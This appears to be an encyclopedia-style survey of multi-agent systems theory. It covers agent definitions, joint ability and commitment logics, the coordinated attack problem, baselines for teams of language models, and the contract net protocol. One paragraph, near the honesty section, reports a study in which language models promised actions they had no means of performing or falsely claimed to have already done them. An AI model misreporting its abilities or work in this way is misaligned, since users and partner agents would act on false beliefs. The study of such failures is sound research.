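# Multi-agent systems theory: how groups of agents come to do what no single agent can

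## Agents, environments and what a group can do

A multi-agent system is a set of agents that each decide for themselves and act in a shared environment. The agents may be robots searching a building together, programs bargaining for different owners, or copies of a language model splitting a programming job. The field grew out of artificial intelligence research around 1980 and overlaps with game theory, economics and the study of distributed computing. Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford computer scientist whose definitions much of the field still uses, recalled in *Rethinking Multi-agent Systems in the Era of LLMs* (2026) that the founding idea was a team of experts cooperating on a problem none of them could solve alone. He thinks large language models have revived this hope.

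In this picture, a group can do things that its members cannot. Sometimes that is plainly true, but sometimes the group has only used more time and computing power than the individual it is compared with. To distinguish these cases, we need to define an agent and a group of agents, and decide what to compare the group with.

### What an agent is

Wooldridge's chapter *Intelligent Agents* gives the usual definition of an agent as a computer system in an environment that acts there on its own to meet the objectives given to it. "On its own" means that no human or other system has to step in, and that the agent controls its internal state and its behaviour.

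Even very simple systems count as agents under this definition. A thermostat does, since it senses whether the room is too cold and switches the heating on or off. So does a small background program that watches for new email and changes an icon when some arrives. MYCIN, an early program that advised doctors on blood infections, does not, because it had no contact with any environment. People typed in the facts and acted on its advice.

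Wooldridge reserves the word "intelligent" for agents that also respond to change in good time, take the initiative in pursuing goals, and interact with other agents. *A Roadmap of Agent Research and Development* (Jennings, Sycara and Wooldridge, 1998) includes this flexibility in the definition of an agent itself, which rules out the thermostat. The thermostat's status matters little, but such inconsistency is typical of the field, and Wooldridge acknowledges that researchers agree on autonomy and little else.

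An agent has at best partial control of its surroundings. A thermostat can switch the heating on, but the room may stay cold if somebody has left the door open. Actions also have preconditions. Wooldridge's example is "lift table", which works only if the table is light enough for the agent to lift.

The formal version takes only a few lines, and Nebel, Becker-Asano and Wölfl (2014), in *Abstract Architectures for Agents*, lecture notes that follow Wooldridge's textbook, set it out clearly. At any instant the environment is in one of a finite set of states, E = {e, e′, …}. The agent has a repertoire of actions, Ac = {α, α′, …}. A run is an alternating sequence of states and actions:

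e₀, α₀, e₁, α₁, e₂, α₂, …

Let Rᴱ be the set of finite runs that end in a state, and Rᴬᶜ the set of those that end in an action. Two functions then take turns. When the run ends in an action, the environment responds, through a function τ from such runs to sets of states:

τ : Rᴬᶜ → ℘(E)

Here ℘(E) is the collection of all subsets of E, so τ returns every state that could come next. If it returns the empty set, the run is over. When the run ends in a state, the agent responds:

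Ag : Rᴱ → Ac

An environment is a triple ⟨E, e₀, τ⟩, where e₀ is the starting state. An agent is a function Ag that gives the next action for every possible history.

For the thermostat, E is {cold, OK} and Ac is {on, off}. The run starts at "cold", and Ag returns "on". Because of the door, τ returns both states, {cold, OK}. If the room warms up, the run becomes cold, on, OK, and Ag returns "off". Wooldridge calls this kind of agent purely reactive because it looks only at the latest state. The general definition lets an agent use the whole history.

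Real agents do not see the whole state either. Wooldridge adds a function, *see*, that maps each state to a percept, the signal the agent receives. An agent cannot distinguish two states that yield the same percept. His example is a thermostat, which detects the temperature but not whether John Major is Prime Minister. This matters a great deal in a group, because different agents can fail to perceive different things.

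The same scheme covers current language-model agents, in which a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, reads the history so far and produces the next action. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) defines such an agent by a function from histories of actions and observations to actions, which is Ag in different notation. An action here is a call to a tool, such as a web search.

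Ag is a slightly loose fit for language models. It always returns the same action for the same run, while a language model's output often varies, even with the randomness setting at zero. La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) note this variation in *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*, a position paper that Wooldridge co-wrote.

In the formal model, saying that an agent "decides" means only that its function returns one action out of several. Saying that an agent believes or wants something goes further, and researchers justify such language by its usefulness. The computer scientist Yoav Shoham gave the standard warning that one could coherently describe a light switch as a cooperative agent that passes current whenever it believes we want it to, but the description gains us nothing because we already understand the switch. Such language can be useful when a system is too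 complicated to explain mechanically.

### From objects to systems of agents

Programmers were using objects, units that hold their own data and exchange messages, long before anyone spoke of agents. An object offers methods, which are operations that other parts of the program can call. Wooldridge distinguishes objects from agents by who decides whether an operation happens. An object can keep its data private, but once it has made a method public, any other object can call that method and it will run. If agent j asks agent i to do something, i may refuse, since the action may not be in i's interest.

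He concedes that a programmer can write a refusal into an object's method, but notes that the object model does not include one. Each agent also runs in its own thread of control, carrying out its own sequence of steps, whereas the standard object model has a single thread for the whole program.

How often an agent refuses requests depends on whose goals it pursues. *Working Together*, the slides to a chapter of Wooldridge's textbook, separates two cases. If one party owns the whole system, it can build benevolent agents, which help each other whenever asked, and this makes the design task much simpler. If the agents represent different people or organisations, they are self-interested and pursue their own or their owner's goals, possibly at the expense of others. The slides treat this as the more general case. Two self-interested agents will still cooperate when doing so benefits both. A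 benevolent agent still differs from an object, because it may refuse a request when it is busy, lacks the skill, or has information that shows the request to be a mistake.

The simplest definition of a multi-agent system is a number of agents that interact with one another, which is roughly the wording of *An Introduction to Multiagent Systems*, the opening slides of the same course. Jennings and colleagues also require the agents to work together on problems "beyond the individual capabilities or knowledge" of each. Botti (2025), in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, likewise writes that no single agent in such a system can reach the overall goal alone. These stronger definitions describe what people hope to get from a multi-agent system, but they exclude any group that does no better than its best member. They therefore settle by definition whether groups gain ability, a question the simpler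 definition leaves open to testing.

Four questions distinguish distributed collectives, which really consist of several agents, from central services that only look as if they do.

| | Central service | Distributed collective |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the information sit? | Wherever the one decision-maker can read it | With the members, each of whom has a part |
| Who decides? | One decision-maker | Each member, about its own actions |
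| Whose goals does it serve? | Those of the service's owner | Those of the members or their owners, which may conflict |
| Can a part refuse? | No, a part runs when called | Yes |

The table omits the number of machines because a service can run on ten thousand computers, each handling part of the work, and still have one decision-maker. According to Jennings and colleagues, participants at the first workshop on distributed artificial intelligence, held at MIT in 1980, decided that their subject was how intelligent problem solvers could coordinate, not how to spread a computation over many machines. This distinction partly answers the complaint, listed in the textbook slides, that the field is "just" distributed systems. Unlike the parts of an ordinary distributed system, agents may not share a designer or a purpose, and they have to work out at run time how to fit their actions together.

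Kim and colleagues apply a similar test to language models. They count a system as a single agent if one model instance does all the reasoning and controls a single loop of perceiving, planning and acting. It remains one agent even if it calls a search engine, runs code and criticises its own drafts.

Their definition of a multi-agent system is broader. It covers any system with more than one model-backed agent, including teams under an orchestrator, a lead agent that splits a task, assigns the parts and assembles the results. Workers in such a team rarely have goals of their own or a real option to refuse, as La Malfa and colleagues complain. In most of the frameworks they examined, orchestrators and fixed workflows steer the models, and developers script the roles in advance. Several "multi-agent" systems amount to a majority vote. On the four questions, many of these systems are closer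 to a central service with several model instances inside it. An experiment that compares an orchestrated team with a single agent may therefore be comparing two central services, which makes its result weaker evidence about distributed collectives than the label "multi-agent" suggests.

Some systems combine distributed and central planning. In early work on air traffic control that Jennings and colleagues describe, each aircraft was an agent that built its own flight plan. When two or more came into conflict, they chose one aircraft, for instance the best informed, to plan for all of them until the conflict was resolved.

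### Coherence, coordination and a couch

Wooldridge describes how well a group works with two terms from Alan Bond and Les Gasser, early researchers in the field. Coherence is how well the system behaves as a unit, judged by a chosen measure such as solution quality or efficient use of resources. Coordination is the degree to which the agents avoid unnecessary activity, including the effort of synchronising and aligning what they do. In a perfectly coordinated system, the agents never get in each other's way, physically or otherwise. *Working Together* also uses "coordination" for the activity of managing dependencies between agents, such as when two people are about to reach the same door at the same moment, or when two people with stacks of paper need the same photocopier.

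A group can be well coordinated without being coherent, as when a hundred agents never collide but never finish anything. It can also reach an excellent result after a great deal of wasted movement, which makes it coherent but poorly coordinated. Coherence has no meaning until someone specifies the dimension on which the group is judged.

One of the textbook's examples of a shared goal is "move the couch". Suppose the couch is too heavy for one agent to move. The environment has two states, couch in place and couch moved, and each of two agents can lift or wait. Of the four combinations of actions, only the one where both lift moves the couch.

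Nothing here is uncertain to someone who sees both agents, A and B, but each agent is part of the other's environment. If A lifts, its τ returns both states, because the outcome depends on what B does. The lecture notes by Nebel and colleagues give two standards of success for a task. The strict standard requires every run an agent could produce to achieve the task, while the lenient one requires only a single successful run. By the lenient standard, A "can" move the couch alone, since there is a run in which B happens to lift as well. By the strict standard, neither agent can move it alone, but the pair can if each follows a rule that returns "lift". This is an emergent capability in the simplest sense, something a group can bring about that no member can bring about alone.

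Two agents that happen to lift at the same moment move the couch as far as two that agreed to, so it is open to dispute whether the first pair had the ability beforehand or were lucky. If one controller drives both pairs of arms, moving the couch takes two lifters but apparently only one decision-maker.

### Four baselines

Most tasks that researchers now set for teams of language models have no barrier like the couch's weight. A single agent can attempt them, and the issue is how often it gets the answer right. A team's score means little without another score to compare it with, and the choice of comparison often determines whether the team seems to do better.

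Take an invented case. Four agents discuss a long series of questions and get 65 per cent of them right. Say that there are some ten thousand questions, so that small differences are not luck. (On a hundred questions, chance alone would routinely move a score by about five points.)

The average member scores 50 when working alone. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "weak synergy", borrowed from organisational psychology, for a team that scores above this average. The team could do so without any useful discussion, by letting its best member answer everything.

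The strongest member scores 60. A team that matches or exceeds its strongest member shows strong synergy, and Pappu and colleagues measure the shortfall as a fraction of that member's score:

relative synergy gap = (strongest member − team) / strongest member

In the invented case this is (60 − 65) / 60, or about −8 per cent, and the minus sign means the team is ahead. But the strongest member is not the strongest on every question. Suppose that on 75 per cent of the questions at least one of the four had the right answer before the discussion. Then on at least ten per cent of the questions somebody was right and the group still got it wrong. A team can therefore beat its best member and still fall well short of the ceiling, the share of questions that at least one member had right, which Pappu and colleagues also compute.

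The best of several independent attempts scores 63. Several agents, or one agent run several times, answer each question without seeing the other attempts, and a judge picks the answer that looks best. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, call this an ensemble and class it as a multi-agent system, as Kim and colleagues do with their "independent" teams. Since the agents never interact, it serves better as a baseline for how much a group gains just from making more attempts. The team's two-point lead over this baseline is the first sign that the discussion itself helped.

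One agent with the whole budget scores 70. In a matched budget, the researcher lets one agent use the same total as all four agents together. The budget is usually a number of tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes, often short words or pieces of longer ones. Token counts are the common measure of how much computing a model has used.

Tran and Kiela match only "thinking tokens", those used for intermediate reasoning, and leave out prompts and final answers. If anything, this favours the team, because its agents also have to read each other's messages, which arrive in their prompts and so are not counted.

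The invented team scores five points below this last baseline, so the same tokens would have been better used on one agent. The team beat the other three baselines, and anyone who compared it only with those would have reported a success. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) argues that beating a single query does not by itself show collective intelligence, and calls for strong baselines, matched budgets and tests that remove parts of the collaboration to see whether the gain survives. The four scores could fall in a different order on another task, and the team might well come first.

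The score of 70 also depends on the assumption that one agent could have had everything the four had. That is usually true in a central service but may not be in a distributed collective. If the facts are split among four firms that will not show each other their files, nobody can build the agent that scores 70, and the fair comparison is with what each firm could do alone. Similarly, an agent with one pair of arms cannot lift both ends of the couch, however many tokens it uses.

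### Four views of where the ability comes from

Researchers give four main accounts of what happens when a group does more than its members could alone. The first is that agents gain a new ability by deliberately cooperating. They take on a goal together, and each correctly believes that some action by the group will reach it, a condition that Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings call joint ability. The second, the coalition view, is that the ability belongs to the set of agents and consists of what that set could bring about whatever everyone else did, even if its members never notice. The third, the self-organisation view, is that the ability arises from simple rules that each agent follows using local information, with no plan for the whole anywhere in the group. The fourth is that a single decision-maker with the same information, budget and means of acting could match whatever the group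 achieves.

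## The view that groups gain ability by deliberate cooperation

*The Cooperative Problem-Solving Process* (Wooldridge and Jennings, 1999) gives the most complete formal account of deliberate cooperation. Its theory, written in logic, follows a group from the moment one agent sees that it could use help to the moment a team acts. On this account, a group can do something together if some action of the group would achieve it and the members all know which action that is. The rest of the theory covers what the agents must believe and want before they use that ability.

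### Why look inside the agents?

Wooldridge and Jennings take an example from the philosopher John Searle. A sudden downpour catches several people in a park, and they all run to the one tree that offers shelter. A group of dancers could make the same movements because their choreography calls for them to converge on the tree. Only the dancers are cooperating, because they run as part of something they mean to do together, while each person in the rain just wants to stay dry, whatever the others do.

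Observers cannot tell the two cases apart by outward behaviour, so the theory defines cooperation by the agents' beliefs and goals. This definition is also practical, because someone who wants to build a cooperating agent needs to know what to put inside it.

The example shows that cooperation differs from coincidence. It does not yet show that cooperating adds any ability, since both groups end up under the tree. The difference appears when we ask when they could do it. The people in the park converge only when it rains, while the dancers can converge whenever they like. (How much a group can manage with no shared goal at all is a matter for the self-organisation view.)

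Wooldridge and Jennings also explain why they do not use game theory, the mathematics of choice among agents whose results depend on one another's choices. They accept that it helps explain when cooperation can arise and is likely to succeed, but they think it is a poor tool for building systems. It assumes that each agent has a utility function, which gives a number to every possible outcome, and that a rational agent chooses the action with the highest expected number. For many real problems, nobody can write those numbers down. Game theory also describes what an ideal agent would choose but does not explain how a real one could work out the choice.

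### What one agent can do

In their logic, time is a tree. There is a single past, and the future branches according to which action comes next. Each basic action belongs to one agent. The main expressions are:

- (Bel i φ): agent i believes φ.
- (Goal i φ): agent i has φ as a goal.
- (Happens α): the sequence of actions α comes next.
- (Agts α g): the members of group g are exactly the agents that α requires. For a single agent, this becomes (Agt α i).
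- A and E: "on every branch" and "on some branch".

Logicians use an idealised model of belief in which an agent's beliefs may be false but never contradict one another, and the agent believes everything that follows from them. No real agent reasons this thoroughly.

The first definition covers what it means for an action to achieve a goal:

(Achieves α φ) = E(Happens α) ∧ A((Happens α) ⇒ (Happens α;φ?))

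The part before the ∧ means that α is possible, since it comes next on some branch. The rest means that α is reliable, since φ is true immediately afterwards on every branch where α comes next. *Formalizing the Cooperative Problem Solving Process* (Wooldridge and Jennings, 1994) gave an earlier version without the possibility condition. Without that condition, an impossible action would count as achieving everything, because there would be no branch on which it happened and failed.

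In the example of the couch that is too heavy for one agent, φ is "the couch has moved". The logic cannot express two simultaneous actions, so α is a sequence in which agent A raises one end and holds it, then agent B raises the other. This sequence achieves φ, but A's lift alone does not, because the couch has not moved yet.

An agent is able to bring about φ, in the basic sense, under this condition:

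(Able₁ i φ) = ∃α · (Bel i [(Agt α i) ∧ (Achieves α φ)]) ∧ (Agt α i) ∧ (Achieves α φ)

In words, there is some action that i correctly believes it can carry out by itself and correctly believes will achieve φ. Because "there is some action" (∃α) stands outside the belief, the agent has to know which action works, not just that one exists. Someone facing a locked safe knows that some combination opens it, and she can dial any combination, but she cannot open the safe in this sense because she does not know which one to dial.

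She might, however, be able to find out. The full definition therefore adds a second possibility:

(Able i φ) = (Able₁ i φ) ∨ (Able₁ i (Able₁ i φ))

If the combination is on a note in the desk drawer, she can open the drawer and read the note, after which she can open the safe. The definition allows only one such step of gathering information. If she first had to read a diary to learn which of a thousand drawers held the note, she would need a second step, and she would not count as able to open the safe unless she could search all the drawers instead.

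Wooldridge and Jennings prove that an able agent believes that it is able. They then assume that an unable agent believes that it is unable. Because an agent's beliefs never contradict one another, no agent in the model believes that it is able when it is not.

No action A can take alone achieves φ, so A cannot move the couch, and A believes this. The same is true of B.

### What a group can do

For a group, belief becomes mutual belief, which means that everyone believes φ, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on without end. The formal definition builds this up one level at a time:

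(E-Bel g φ 0) = φ
(E-Bel g φ u+1) = ∀i · (i ∈ g) ⇒ (Bel i (E-Bel g φ u))
(M-Bel g φ) = (E-Bel g φ u) for every u

The extra levels of knowledge can change what a group is able to do. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) illustrates this with an old puzzle about muddy children. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. The first time, both say no. Alice now reasons that if her forehead were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and known at once that he was muddy. So she must be muddy, and she says yes the second time, as does Bob.

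Both children already knew what their father told them, since each could see a muddy face. But if he had not said it aloud, they would have kept answering no forever. Before the announcement, Alice did not know that Bob knew, because Bob might have been looking at a clean forehead. After it, each child knew that the other knew, which let them solve a problem they could not solve before.

Joint ability uses the same formula as individual ability, with mutual belief in place of belief and a group in place of an agent:

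(J-Able₁ g φ) = ∃α · (M-Bel g [(Agts α g) ∧ (Achieves α φ)]) ∧ (Agts α g) ∧ (Achieves α φ)
(J-Able g φ) = (J-Able₁ g φ) ∨ (J-Able₁ g (J-Able₁ g φ))

A and B are jointly able to move a couch if lifting it together would move it, they mutually believe this, and they mutually believe that they are the two agents needed to do it. Two strangers who happen to lift the same couch had no joint ability beforehand and succeeded by luck. If A knows the trick and B does not, they may still be jointly able under the second part of the definition, as long as they mutually believe that some joint step, such as A explaining and B nodding, would leave them both knowing it. B has to do something, even if only nod, because the definition counts only actions that involve every member.

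This definition does not require a shared goal. Two neighbours who loathe each other have the joint ability to move the couch if they both know that they could lift it together. The group therefore has the ability before its members cooperate. In this theory, joint ability requires shared knowledge of what to do as well as enough strength, and the group uses that knowledge through deliberate cooperation.

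### From needing help to acting as a team

Cooperation starts with recognition, when an agent sees potential for cooperation:

(PfC i φ) = (Goal i φ) ∧ (Bel i ¬φ) ∧ ∃g · (Bel i (J-Able g φ)) ∧ [(Unable i φ) ∨ (Bel i ∀α · (Agt α i) ∧ (Achieves α φ) ⇒ (Goal i (Doesn't α)))]

Agent i wants φ, believes that φ is not yet true, and believes that a particular group can bring it about. Either i cannot bring about φ alone, or i would rather not perform any of the actions by which it could do so. Someone strong enough to move a couch alone might still want help to avoid a back injury. As with actions, i must know which group is suitable, not just believe that one exists. Wooldridge and Jennings admit that this is probably too strict, because it excludes an agent that broadcasts its problem and waits for offers, as in the contract net.

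Taken literally, this formula cannot be satisfied. Potential for cooperation requires an agent to have φ as a goal and to believe φ is false, but the appendix to the same paper proves that an agent with φ as a goal does not believe φ is false. This is easy to fix by taking the goal to be that φ becomes true at some point.

The belief about the group raises a deeper difficulty. Wooldridge and Jennings prove that a group with joint ability mutually believes that it has this ability. So if A correctly believes that A and B are jointly able to move the couch, B must already believe it too. In ordinary life, though, often only one person has noticed that the two can do something together, and that person tells the other.

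In the second stage, team formation, A looks for help. The theory treats this as an attempt, which has a result the agent hopes for and a lesser one that counts as an honest effort. Suppose A says, "Could you help me with this couch? I think the two of us can lift it." A hopes to form a pre-team with B, in which the two mutually believe that they can move the couch and that each is committed to moving it for as long as A wants it moved. The lesser result is that B understands that A wants the couch moved and that A thinks the two of them could do it, even if B declines to help.

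A pre-team has not yet chosen an action. In plan formation, the group tries to agree on one. To count as having tried, the group needs at least one member to propose a plan it believes will work. Members who favor or oppose a plan say so. For example, B may suggest dragging the couch, and A may object that this could damage the floor.

If they agree, they become a team and reach the last stage, team action:

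(Team g φ i) = ∃α · (M-Bel g (Achieves α φ)) ∧ (J-Intend g α (Goal i φ))

The group's members mutually believe that action α will achieve goal φ, and they have a joint intention to do α because agent i wants φ. A joint intention is a commitment by the whole group that its members will at some point mutually believe α is about to happen, and that α will then happen. For simplicity, the model leaves out the fact that real groups often go back a stage when something fails.

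### Joint commitments and conventions

Suppose the couch jams in the doorway, and only A can see that it will never fit through. If A puts down one end and leaves, B is left holding the other. For such cases, Wooldridge and Jennings separate a commitment, which is a pledge, from a convention, which is a rule for when the pledge lapses and what the agent must do then. A convention is a set of pairs, each made up of a condition and a goal. An agent that comes to believe the condition must adopt the goal. Their basic convention has three pairs, with the conditions that φ is already true, that φ can never come true, and that the group's reason for wanting φ no longer holds. In each case, the goal is for the whole group to mutually believe that the condition holds.

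An agent that believes the couch has moved, will never move, or no longer needs to move must try to make that belief mutual. The joint commitment ends only when one of these beliefs is mutual. So A has to tell B about the doorway, and would also have to tell B if the new flat came with a couch.

The three rules come largely from *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990), which argues for them with the example of a convoy. A knows the way to B's house and leads, and B follows until the road looks familiar. If each merely intends to do their part as long as the other does, nothing stops A from speeding off on realising that they are lost. Even if both drivers are considerate, A may drive on when B pulls over with engine trouble, thinking that B now knows the way. B may foresee this and be afraid to pull over.

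Their remedy is the joint persistent goal. Two agents have one when they mutually believe that p is not yet true and that both want it, and each keeps at least a "weak goal" until they mutually believe that p is true, impossible or no longer worth pursuing. An agent with a weak goal either still wants p, or has privately found that one of those three conditions holds and wants its partner to know too. Levesque and colleagues prove that this private discovery replaces the agent's commitment to p with a commitment to tell its partner. The theory therefore predicts communication. Each agent also has a reason to keep going when in doubt, since its partner would say if the effort were futile.

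Wooldridge and Jennings made the convention a separate part that a designer can replace, whereas Levesque and colleagues had built it into the definition of commitment. But the 1999 version requires each agent to keep φ as a goal until the group reaches mutual belief, even after the agent has privately learned that φ is impossible, and the logic does not allow an agent to have a goal it believes impossible. The weak goal was meant to handle this case, and the 1994 version also handled it by letting the agent drop the goal but keep the duty to tell the group.

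The main rival theory is SharedPlans. *Collaborative plans for complex group action* (Grosz and Kraus, 1996) illustrates it with Kate and Dan, who are making dinner. Kate makes the appetizer, Dan makes lasagna, and they make the dessert together. They need mutual beliefs about how to make the dinner, though they may have only partly worked out the method. Each must also intend that the dinner happen and that the other succeed. Because Kate intends that Dan be able to make the lasagna, she will not take the only large pan, even though she does not intend to make lasagna herself. The theory reduces cooperation to individual intentions and beliefs, including mutual beliefs.

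In the theory of Levesque and colleagues, an agent that gives up on the shared goal must tell its partners. Grosz and Kraus think this is too rigid, because some people explain themselves when they drop out and others do not, and a designer can build either kind of agent. Their theory also requires less prior knowledge. Kate can have a plan to make mushroom puffs before she has found a recipe, and a group may have to combine partial recipes from several members. The group could then end up with a method that none of its members knew at the start. Joint ability covers this only when the members mutually believe from the outset that one joint step will give them all the method.

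### Messages that may not arrive

Both theories rely on mutual belief, which the coordinated attack problem shows is hard to reach. The computer scientist Jim Gray formalised the problem in 1978, and *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (2026) describes it as the first problem in distributed computing to be proved unsolvable.

Two generals are camped on hills on either side of an enemy. If both attack at once they win, and if only one attacks he loses. They can communicate only by a messenger, who may get lost or captured. General A sends "Let's attack at dawn". He will not attack unless he knows the message arrived, so B sends back an acknowledgement. But B knows A will not attack without it, so B needs to know the acknowledgement arrived, and so on.

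No number of messages is enough to guarantee a joint attack. Halpern and Moses's version of the proof uses induction on the number of messages delivered. If none is delivered, B has never heard of the plan, so there is no joint attack. Suppose that k messages are too few but k + 1 would be enough. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since neither general ever attacks alone, the other must attack even if it does not arrive. The last message therefore made no difference, and k messages would have been enough, which is a contradiction. It follows that neither general attacks under any plan that rules out a lone attack.

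Halpern and Moses trace this to common knowledge, the equivalent of mutual belief for things the agents know rather than believe. They prove that generals who follow a correct plan have common knowledge of the attack whenever they attack. They also prove that, if messages can always go missing, sending them cannot make anything common knowledge that would not have become so anyway. Wooldridge and Jennings accept this and call mutual belief an idealisation that no system with unreliable communication can achieve.

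How much this damages the theory depends on the system. Halpern and Moses note that if several processors work from one shared memory, the levels of knowledge become equivalent, and whatever one processor knows from that memory is common knowledge. A central service can therefore establish mutual belief with little effort, so the problem arises in distributed collectives, whose members have to send each other messages.

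Belief is also easier to reach than knowledge, because a belief can be false. If two agents both assume that the phone line never fails, then after a single call they can mutually believe that they will meet at the couch at noon, and most days they will both be there. Halpern and Moses study when such an assumption is safe, and their condition is that the agents never encounter anything that contradicts it.

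Gonczarowski and Moses (2023), in *Common Knowledge, Regained*, deal with a milder problem, in which every message arrives but nobody knows exactly when. Under the usual definition, common knowledge has to reach everyone at the same instant, so even a second's uncertainty about delivery rules it out, and nothing said in a video call ever becomes common knowledge. They redefine it as what each agent knows at its own moment, the sender when she sends and the receiver when he receives. A general whose messenger is certain to arrive within two hours can then start preparing as soon as the messenger leaves. This works because every message sent is sure to arrive, so it does not help Gray's generals, whose messenger may never arrive.

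### Honesty, negotiation and empty promises

Potential partners also need a reason to help, and the theory does not provide one. Wooldridge and Jennings insist that a theory of cooperation must not assume benevolence, because autonomous agents join in only if they choose to. But in their account of team formation, the group proceeds if it is "helpfully inclined", and they leave the reasons to each application. They also assume that agents are honest about their goals and preferences. Levesque and colleagues acknowledge that this excludes a lot, because if either side suspects the other, or merely believes that the other suspects it, there is no mutual belief and hence no joint commitment. This is why treaties depend on verification.

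Game theory works well for determining when agents benefit from cooperating and for designing rules that make honesty their best strategy. There may be good reasons to reject it as a tool for building multi-agent systems, but agents with different owners would then need some other way to do both.

Wooldridge and Jennings also treat negotiation lightly. They say that a rigorous formal account is beyond the scope of their paper, and they give only the weakest conditions under which one could say that negotiation took place. They take conventions as given and do not explain how a group agrees on one, which their logic cannot express because it cannot quantify over its own formulas.

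Recent experiments suggest that these gaps matter. *Sanzaru* (2026) is a benchmark in which teams of language models must work out their own way to communicate. Across seven models, communication failures accounted for about 60 per cent of the lost games and faulty reasoning for about 25 per cent. These percentages are rough because language models classified the failures. For two of the models, most of the communication failures came from teams that never settled on a shared code, which is simpler than a convention about dropping commitments. Writing everything down does not solve the problem either. *Shared Understanding in Human-AI Teams* (2026), which still draws on joint commitment and SharedPlans, points out that participants may read the same written goal differently and that the goal may go out of date.

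The assumption that agents never overrate themselves is less well supported. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, tested language models on 293 requests such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning". Four small models, with no tools and no information about their own situation, failed in 45.9 per cent of their responses by promising things they had no means of doing or claiming to have done them already. OpenAI's much stronger GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4 per cent. Its rate was lower mainly because it declined or asked a question instead. Adding a few sentences stating what the system could and could not do cut the small models' failures on impossible requests by nearly half.

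The models made these promises to a human user in a single exchange, so the figures do not measure teamwork. The gap between the models suggests that the problem shrinks as models improve, but every model, including the strongest, sometimes promised something that it had a tool for and then never used the tool. A partner who relied on such a promise would have a false belief about what the group could do, and joint ability requires that belief to be true.

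### A specification and not a program

Wooldridge and Jennings answer some of these objections in advance. They intend their theory as a specification, a description of how a cooperating system should behave, not as a program to run. Running it directly would require a computer to work out whether formulas in this logic can be satisfied, which is extremely hard even for much simpler versions. Instead, a designer uses the theory to identify the data structures an agent needs (beliefs, goals, commitments and conventions) and writes ordinary code to maintain them. Grosz and Kraus say much the same about SharedPlans.

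This is a fair answer to the complaint about mutual belief. Engineers often design towards an ideal they cannot reach, and an agent that tries to keep its partners informed is useful even if it never reaches the infinitely many levels of mutual belief. But the answer weakens their criticism that game theory is not computational, since their own theory does not run either. It also does not address the missing motives and the assumed honesty, which are gaps in the specification itself.

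Some evidence suggests that designers can use such a specification. Jennings turned a refined version of joint intentions into working rules for agents that managed electricity transport, and compared them with agents that had no explicit model of joint intention. According to Grosz and Kraus, the results suggest that less work is wasted when agents tell the group that they cannot do their part. In that system, though, a central organiser chose the overall method and assigned the tasks, so the experiments tested the duty to tell others but provided little evidence on whether agents can form a team by themselves.

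## How cooperating agents divide work and combine results

A team that shares a goal still has to divide the work and combine the results. Wooldridge and Jennings leave most of this open, because their theory has the group agree on a plan but does not cover how anyone comes up with one. Researchers in cooperative distributed problem solving study that question.

*Trends in Cooperative Distributed Problem Solving*, a late-1980s survey by Durfee, Lesser and Corkill, is about how a loosely coupled network of problem solvers can solve problems that are beyond any one of them. "Loosely coupled" means that the agents spend much more time computing than communicating. Each can make some progress alone, but none has enough expertise, resources and information for the whole job. In the survey's example of designing a house, one agent knows about the strength of materials, another about how much space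 different rooms need, and others about plumbing and wiring.

### Who splits the problem?

*Working Together* describes three stages. Decomposition splits the problem into smaller ones, which may be split again. Agents then solve these sub-problems, usually sharing some information as they go. Synthesis combines the partial answers into one. A designer must decide who does the work at each stage, and for decomposition and synthesis the choice depends on who understands how the task is structured.

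In the house example, the plumbing agent may not know that the design also needs a wiring plan. An architect agent that does know can use that knowledge to divide the job and check that the finished parts fit together, so the specialists only need to understand their own parts.

Other problems are already divided when the agents start work. For example, stations that track aircraft from different places pick up different signals. Synthesis is the hard part, because no station knows at the start how its signals fit into the overall picture. Durfee and colleagues call an approach that starts by dividing the problem top-down, and one that starts from the pieces bottom-up. Top-down problems mainly need task sharing, in which agents hand out parts of the job, while bottom-up problems mainly need result sharing, in which agents pass on what they have found.

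Durfee and colleagues also give reasons for building a network instead of one more powerful problem solver. Many cheap processors can work in parallel. Sensors and robots are often already spread out, and sending short summaries to a neighbour takes less communication than sending raw data to a central site. Separate specialist programs are also easier to build and debug than one large program.

Early researchers mostly left out central control because they considered it contrary to their subject, problems where a single coordinator would be too slow, too overloaded with messages or too risky to rely on. This choice of problems limits what we can learn from the early work about how groups compare with central controllers. The researchers also worked with prototypes and simulations, and no such network was in real use when the survey appeared.

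### The contract net, message by message

*The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes the best-known method of task sharing, the contract net, which is modelled on how firms negotiate contracts. The agent that hands out a task is its manager, and an agent that carries it out is a contractor. These roles last for only one task, so an agent can manage one task while working as a contractor on another.

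Smith's example is a network that maps vehicle traffic over a large area. Some nodes have plenty of processing power but no sensors, and others have sensors but little processing power.

The process starts with recognition, as in Wooldridge and Jennings's theory. Node 25 has to gather signals from area A, but it has no sensors and does not know which nodes could help.

Node 25 then sends every node an announcement with four parts: a short description of the task, including the manager's position; the conditions for bidding, which are having a sensor and being in area A; the information a bid must contain, which is the bidder's position and the name and type of each of its sensors; and a deadline.

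Each sensor node decides for itself whether to bid. It may hear from several managers, and it prefers the nearest one because that reduces communication problems. It waits until just before the nearest manager's deadline to bid. Node 42's bid gives its position and lists three sensors.

The manager, however, needs contractors spread across its area with a good variety of sensors, so it chooses bids that together provide both. Its award to node 42 specifies two of the three sensors. Each side has chosen the other by its own criteria, which Smith calls mutual selection.

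In the last stage, expediting, the contractor does the work and reports the results. It can also divide its task and announce the pieces, which makes it a manager too. If a contractor fails, its manager can detect this and announce the task again.

A later standard from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) gives each message a fixed label. The manager sends a "cfp" (call for proposals), and the other agents reply "propose" or "refuse". The manager answers each proposal with "accept" or "reject". The contractor finishes by sending either "inform" with a result or "failure".

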